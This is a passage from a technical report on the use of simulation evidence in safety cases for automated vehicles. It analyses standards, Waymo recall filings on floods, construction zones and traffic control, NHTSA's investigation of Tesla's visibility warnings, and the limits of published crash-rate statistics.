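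This would give the fixed part of the safety case a much firmer basis than SMIRK's invented landscape, at least for the season in which the train recorded it. The moving part still contains only what the hazard analysis identified. The first of the study's nine requirements for a railway simulator is that test scenarios must cover the domain completely. In open surroundings, where complete coverage is impossible, a train must instead recognize when it has left its ODD and stop or hand over control. The safety case then needs evidence that the train will recognize this, which is again a claim about unfamiliar conditions. The proposal has not been tested in experiments, so nobody knows yet how well a detector's results on such a model would match those on the real line.

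### What standards and regulators require

Carmakers divide the safety argument between two main standards, ISO 26262 for hazards from malfunctions and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when nothing is broken, including those from triggering conditions. Under ISO 21448, engineers test the dangerous scenarios they know, search for unknown ones, and estimate the risk that remains. SMIRK's safety case follows the process in a draft of ISO 21448, the final version of which came out in June 2022. Borg and colleagues point out that the developer still has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

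ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements, analysis and verification for datasets, and for an assurance argument for the AI system. It is a "publicly available specification", a preliminary document that can later become a full standard.

Neither standard makes simulated evidence acceptable by itself. The European regulation on fully automated vehicles, (EU) 2022/1426, goes further by requiring manufacturers to show that their simulation is credible. Like earlier UN guidance, it bases credibility on five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the ODD and the purpose of the test. The global regulations of June 2026 add a similar documentation requirement.

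SMIRK and TaxiNet have good evidence for some of these properties, because their developers documented the scenarios and published the limits of their tests. But neither study compared its simulated images with real ones, so neither could demonstrate accuracy. To do that, a manufacturer would need paired tests, like those with the pedestrian dummy on the Californian track, across as much of the ODD as possible.

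For some conditions, it is practical to check simulated images against real ones. Boeing could park an aircraft at marked positions on a real runway, photograph its shadow through a clear afternoon, and compare the network's errors on those photographs with its errors on matching X-Plane images. This would take a few days and would test the assumption behind the most interesting TaxiNet result. The same comparison would be much harder for a rare storm or a failing camera.

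## What deployed vehicles have met on the road

Vehicles in public service meet conditions that test engineers did not choose, so their failures are evidence about the developer's whole process, including any simulation. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a report describing the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. For a self-driving car, the remedy is usually a software update or a limit on where it may drive, so a recall may not require a visit to a workshop.

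Waymo filed four such recalls between May and November 2026, and NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's cars warn drivers when the cameras' view is poor. The recall reports are a better source than news stories for dates and numbers, but the company writes them, and they cover only failures that somebody noticed.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

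Perception therefore worked at least in part. The failure was either in judging how dangerous the water was or in choosing how to respond. The filing doesn't specify which, and the field for the cause of the defect is blank. Depth may have been the difficulty, since a camera or lidar can detect a sheet of water without measuring how deep it is.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the flood risk was high. This interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) but didn't change how a car reacts to deep water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In May, NHTSA (2026) asked Waymo for an amended report because the final remedy was missing. Waymo told TTNews (2026) that it was working on additional software safeguards.

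This kind of operating limit works only if somebody knows about the flood before the car gets there. Carscoops' *Waymo's Self-Driving Brain Can't Spot A Closed Freeway* describes a Waymo car that sat in floodwater in Atlanta for close to an hour, apparently in May, which would be after the new limits. It also reports that the company paused service in several cities.

Waymo's cars had nearly the opposite problem on November 18, when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, in some places up to three feet deep. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) collects local press reports from that day. One car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes, and other drivers steered into deeper water to get around it. A passenger crossing the city said the car had pulled over about ten times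 in an hour and a half. Another waited half an hour while three remote specialists tried to move the car to the next lane. Waymo then suspended service for the rest of the day.

These events show that stopping isn't always a safe state. The simulated self-parking car from Denso could stop for anything unfamiliar with little harm, but a robotaxi that stops in the last open lane of a flooding street creates a hazard for everybody else. The events don't show that the recall remedy failed, because it applied to faster roads and the cars in San Francisco did stop.

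The stalled cars also depended on a limited number of human operators. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that 1,600 Waymo cars stalled during a power cut the year before because each needed a person to confirm that it could cross a junction with dead traffic lights, and the requests overwhelmed the system. Simulating one car at one such junction would not reveal this problem, however realistic the images. Engineers would have to simulate the whole fleet and its operators during the same power cut.

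### Freeway construction zones

The construction-zone recall has the most detailed record. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, describes two kinds of event. In Phoenix in April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones because, according to the filing, they failed to recognize the signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

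According to the filing, the cars in the Bay Area events failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. The first is a perception failure. The second is a wrong ranking of risks, which could happen even if the car detected every cone correctly, for example if it swerved between cones to get away from a slow truck.

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it calls operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. Those measures didn't prevent the May events. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again, decided on June 8 to issue a recall and began updating the software on June 16. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway trips resumed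 on June 25.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the later numbers from the November recall documents:

| Period | Reported events |
|---|---|
| April 11 (Phoenix) | 1 |
| April 19 (Phoenix) | 5 |
| May 18 (Bay Area) | 7 |
| *June 16–29: software update* | |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 |
| November 9 | 3 |

The remedy clearly didn't eliminate the problem, but it is harder to tell whether the problem became less frequent. The spring total is 13 events over 38 days, and the autumn total is 11 over 40 days. However, the definition of an event may differ between the two filings, and the June filing mentions "other events" without listing them. The fleet had also grown. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, nobody outside the company can calculate a rate.

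The events are also far from independent. Twelve of the 13 spring events happened on two days, presumably because many cars with the same software met the same closure or similar ones. A fleet can repeat one mistake all day, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at the same cones. The 13 events may therefore represent only two or three distinct situations, which matters when a developer uses such a log to estimate how many types of event remain unseen.

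### California's restriction and the November recalls

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Motor1, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV's reason as "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", despite corrective actions.

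Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101, but it stopped freeway trips in all its markets. To resume them in California, it must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. The DMV has not set a timetable.

The Interstate 280 incident involved what Californians call a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody passes, usually to clear the road ahead for workers or an accident. Waymo's June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, this applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open freeway could easily fall outside that condition, in which case the update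 would not have changed how the car responded.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo has no final remedy yet and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. It reports no collisions or injuries from these events.

The other recall concerns how Waymo's cars respond to police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Shepardson (2026), in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo completed the software update on November 6, so there has been little time to find out whether it works.

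This resembles an earlier recall, in which Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In both cases the car responded correctly at first and then moved too soon. Single images would not reveal this error, however many officers and buses they contained. The test has to run long enough to catch the car moving off, and it has to include the moment when a van drives between the car and the officer.

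The school-bus update may not have worked either. Shepardson reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November into whether it had failed, because most of the known violations happened after the company said it had installed the update.

### Tesla's warnings of poor visibility

The Tesla investigation concerns the "degradation detection system" in Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision, using cameras alone. Tesla added this software when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. It was meant to detect when glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras, and to warn the driver early enough to take over. Glare, fog and dust are triggering conditions rather than faults, but the software resembles a fault detector because its task is much like recognizing a dirty lens.

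NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they are known to have failed. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury, and lists six more incidents for analysis.

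In the crashes that the investigators reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that had impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception and the monitor meant to catch its errors therefore failed together, which is a risk for any monitor that depends on the same cameras. The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration reduced this risk by also using GPS and acceleration sensors.

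Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA closed the preliminary stage, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine.

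In a July 2 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for much of the evidence that the Waymo filings lack. For two versions of the warning software, Tesla must give the sizes of the training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples in each with fog, glare or airborne dust, and the dates it expanded the datasets. It must also provide counts of correct and false alarms and of correct and missed detections, the alarm threshold, and ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers an alarm.

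Those numbers could narrow down the cause considerably, especially if Tesla broke down the errors by condition:

- If the datasets contained hardly any dust, the problem would look like a gap in coverage.
- If they contained plenty of dust and the software still missed it in Tesla's own tests, the network, its labels or the alarm threshold would be more likely causes.
- If the software did well on dust in those tests but badly on the road, the examples were probably unlike real dust in some important way.

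The letter also covers causes unrelated to training data. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes impaired real detections. A detector trained on excellent data can still warn too late if engineers set its threshold high to avoid annoying drivers.

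The question about datasets doesn't distinguish real examples from simulated ones, but another request covers any simulations related to the alleged defect. Tesla's reply was due on August 12, and the company may ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. The letter refers to an "alleged defect" and a "potential failure", so at that stage NHTSA had not concluded that the system was defective.

### Were the conditions missing from simulation?

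A vehicle can fail in a condition because its developers never thought of it, because they simulated it badly, or because the system mishandled it despite good simulation. The first explanation doesn't fit most of these cases. Waymo's car detected the flood, and the company described its new limits as excluding "additional" conditions, which suggests it already excluded some. Road authorities had planned the Phoenix closures and put up signs. The car at the junction obeyed the officer at first. Tesla had built a system specifically to detect poor visibility.

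The traffic break comes closest to an unknown condition. Hogan writes that it confused him too when he was new to California, but that he naturally slowed down and stayed behind the police car. But California's police use traffic breaks routinely, so an engineer who asked them for a list of unusual manoeuvres would probably have learned about this one.

These failures arose from particular situations within familiar categories, so Koopman's objection that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of is not enough to explain them. One simulated example with a neat line of cones would have filled the "freeway construction" row in a coverage table, even if no example also included a second hazard that made the gap between the cones look like a better path.

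The public record doesn't show whether the cause was poor simulation or mishandling. Waymo's May and June filings don't mention simulation or training data, and the cause is blank in both. The existence of the Waymo World Model doesn't show whether engineers used it for deep water or closed lanes, or how realistic the results were.

At least three explanations for the flood incident fit the filing equally well. Engineers may never have tested a car with deep water on a fast road. They may have tested it in a simulator that reproduced the look of water but not its force, so that driving through slowly always succeeded. Or the simulation may have been accurate, and the planner may have only slowed down because the software treated most water as shallow, as most water on roads is. The remedies would be, respectively, new scenarios, better physics and a different rule for uncertain depth.

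Waymo could distinguish some of these by replaying the recorded events in its simulator with the software the cars had at the time. For example, it could reconstruct the May 18 closure and run the old software through it a hundred times, with small changes to the traffic. If the simulated car often drove between the cones, the simulator could have exposed the defect, but Waymo either hadn't run the scenario or had overlooked the result. If the car always stayed out, the simulator must differ from the road in some way that matters. *X-World 1.6* describes a similar check with failures from recorded drives. Such a replay would take far less effort than new track tests, and regulators could reasonably ask for it with every recall of a self-driving car.

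Waymo's June update changed both how its cars recognize construction zones and the priority they give them, so the company evidently thought that both needed work. More simulated images of cones would address only recognition. Similar events happened again in October, which suggests that the tests before the release did not represent the closures the cars later met. The recurrence doesn't show whether those tests took place in simulation, on a closed course or on public roads.

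As far as the filings and investigation documents show, all of these cases involved triggering conditions, not a broken sensor, motor or computer. They therefore provide no evidence about how well detectors trained on simulated faults would recognize faults in the field, a question that the experiments with drones and robot arms also left open. A robotaxi company can replace a failing part at its depot without filing anything, so recall reports may be the wrong place to look for such evidence. Maintenance records would be better, but companies seldom publish them.

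### Crash rates and prevented failures

A list of failures can make a fleet seem more dangerous than it is. Motor1 reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, over the miles its cars have driven without a person at the wheel. A rate 82% below the 2013 figure for American drivers would be about 14 reported injuries per 100 million miles. This is only a rough illustration, because Waymo counts crashes rather than injured people and compares itself with drivers in similar conditions, not with the national average.

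The company calculated these percentages itself, and they depend on which human drivers it chose for comparison. City streets have more crashes per mile than freeways, so a benchmark with the wrong mix of roads would distort the result. The figure for serious crashes is also less certain than it looks, because such crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 40 over the same distance and Waymo's cars had two, the estimated reduction would be 95%, but because of chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82%, which would still be a large improvement, to 99%.

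A fleet can have a good crash rate and still be recalled repeatedly. The 11 closed-lane events this autumn caused no collisions, so they don't appear in the crash rate. But 11 entries without a collision are statistically compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry, even if all 11 were independent. Construction workers bear that risk, and an average over millions of ordinary miles is a poor measure of it. The recalls also don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers in construction zones, since nobody has published a comparable count of people who drive past cones.

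Crash rates also can't show how much simulation contributed, because they measure the combined effect of sensors, software, maps, operating limits, remote assistance and tests of every kind. Isolating simulation's effect would require comparison with an otherwise identical fleet developed without simulation, which no company will build.

Public records don't show the dangerous defects that engineers found in simulation and fixed before release, because those defects never lead to a recall. A developer whose simulator caught 990 of 1,000 dangerous defects would file ten recalls, the same number as a developer that had only ten defects and caught none of them in simulation. Developers could show the difference by publishing whether each safety defect they fix was first found in simulation, on a test track or on a public road.
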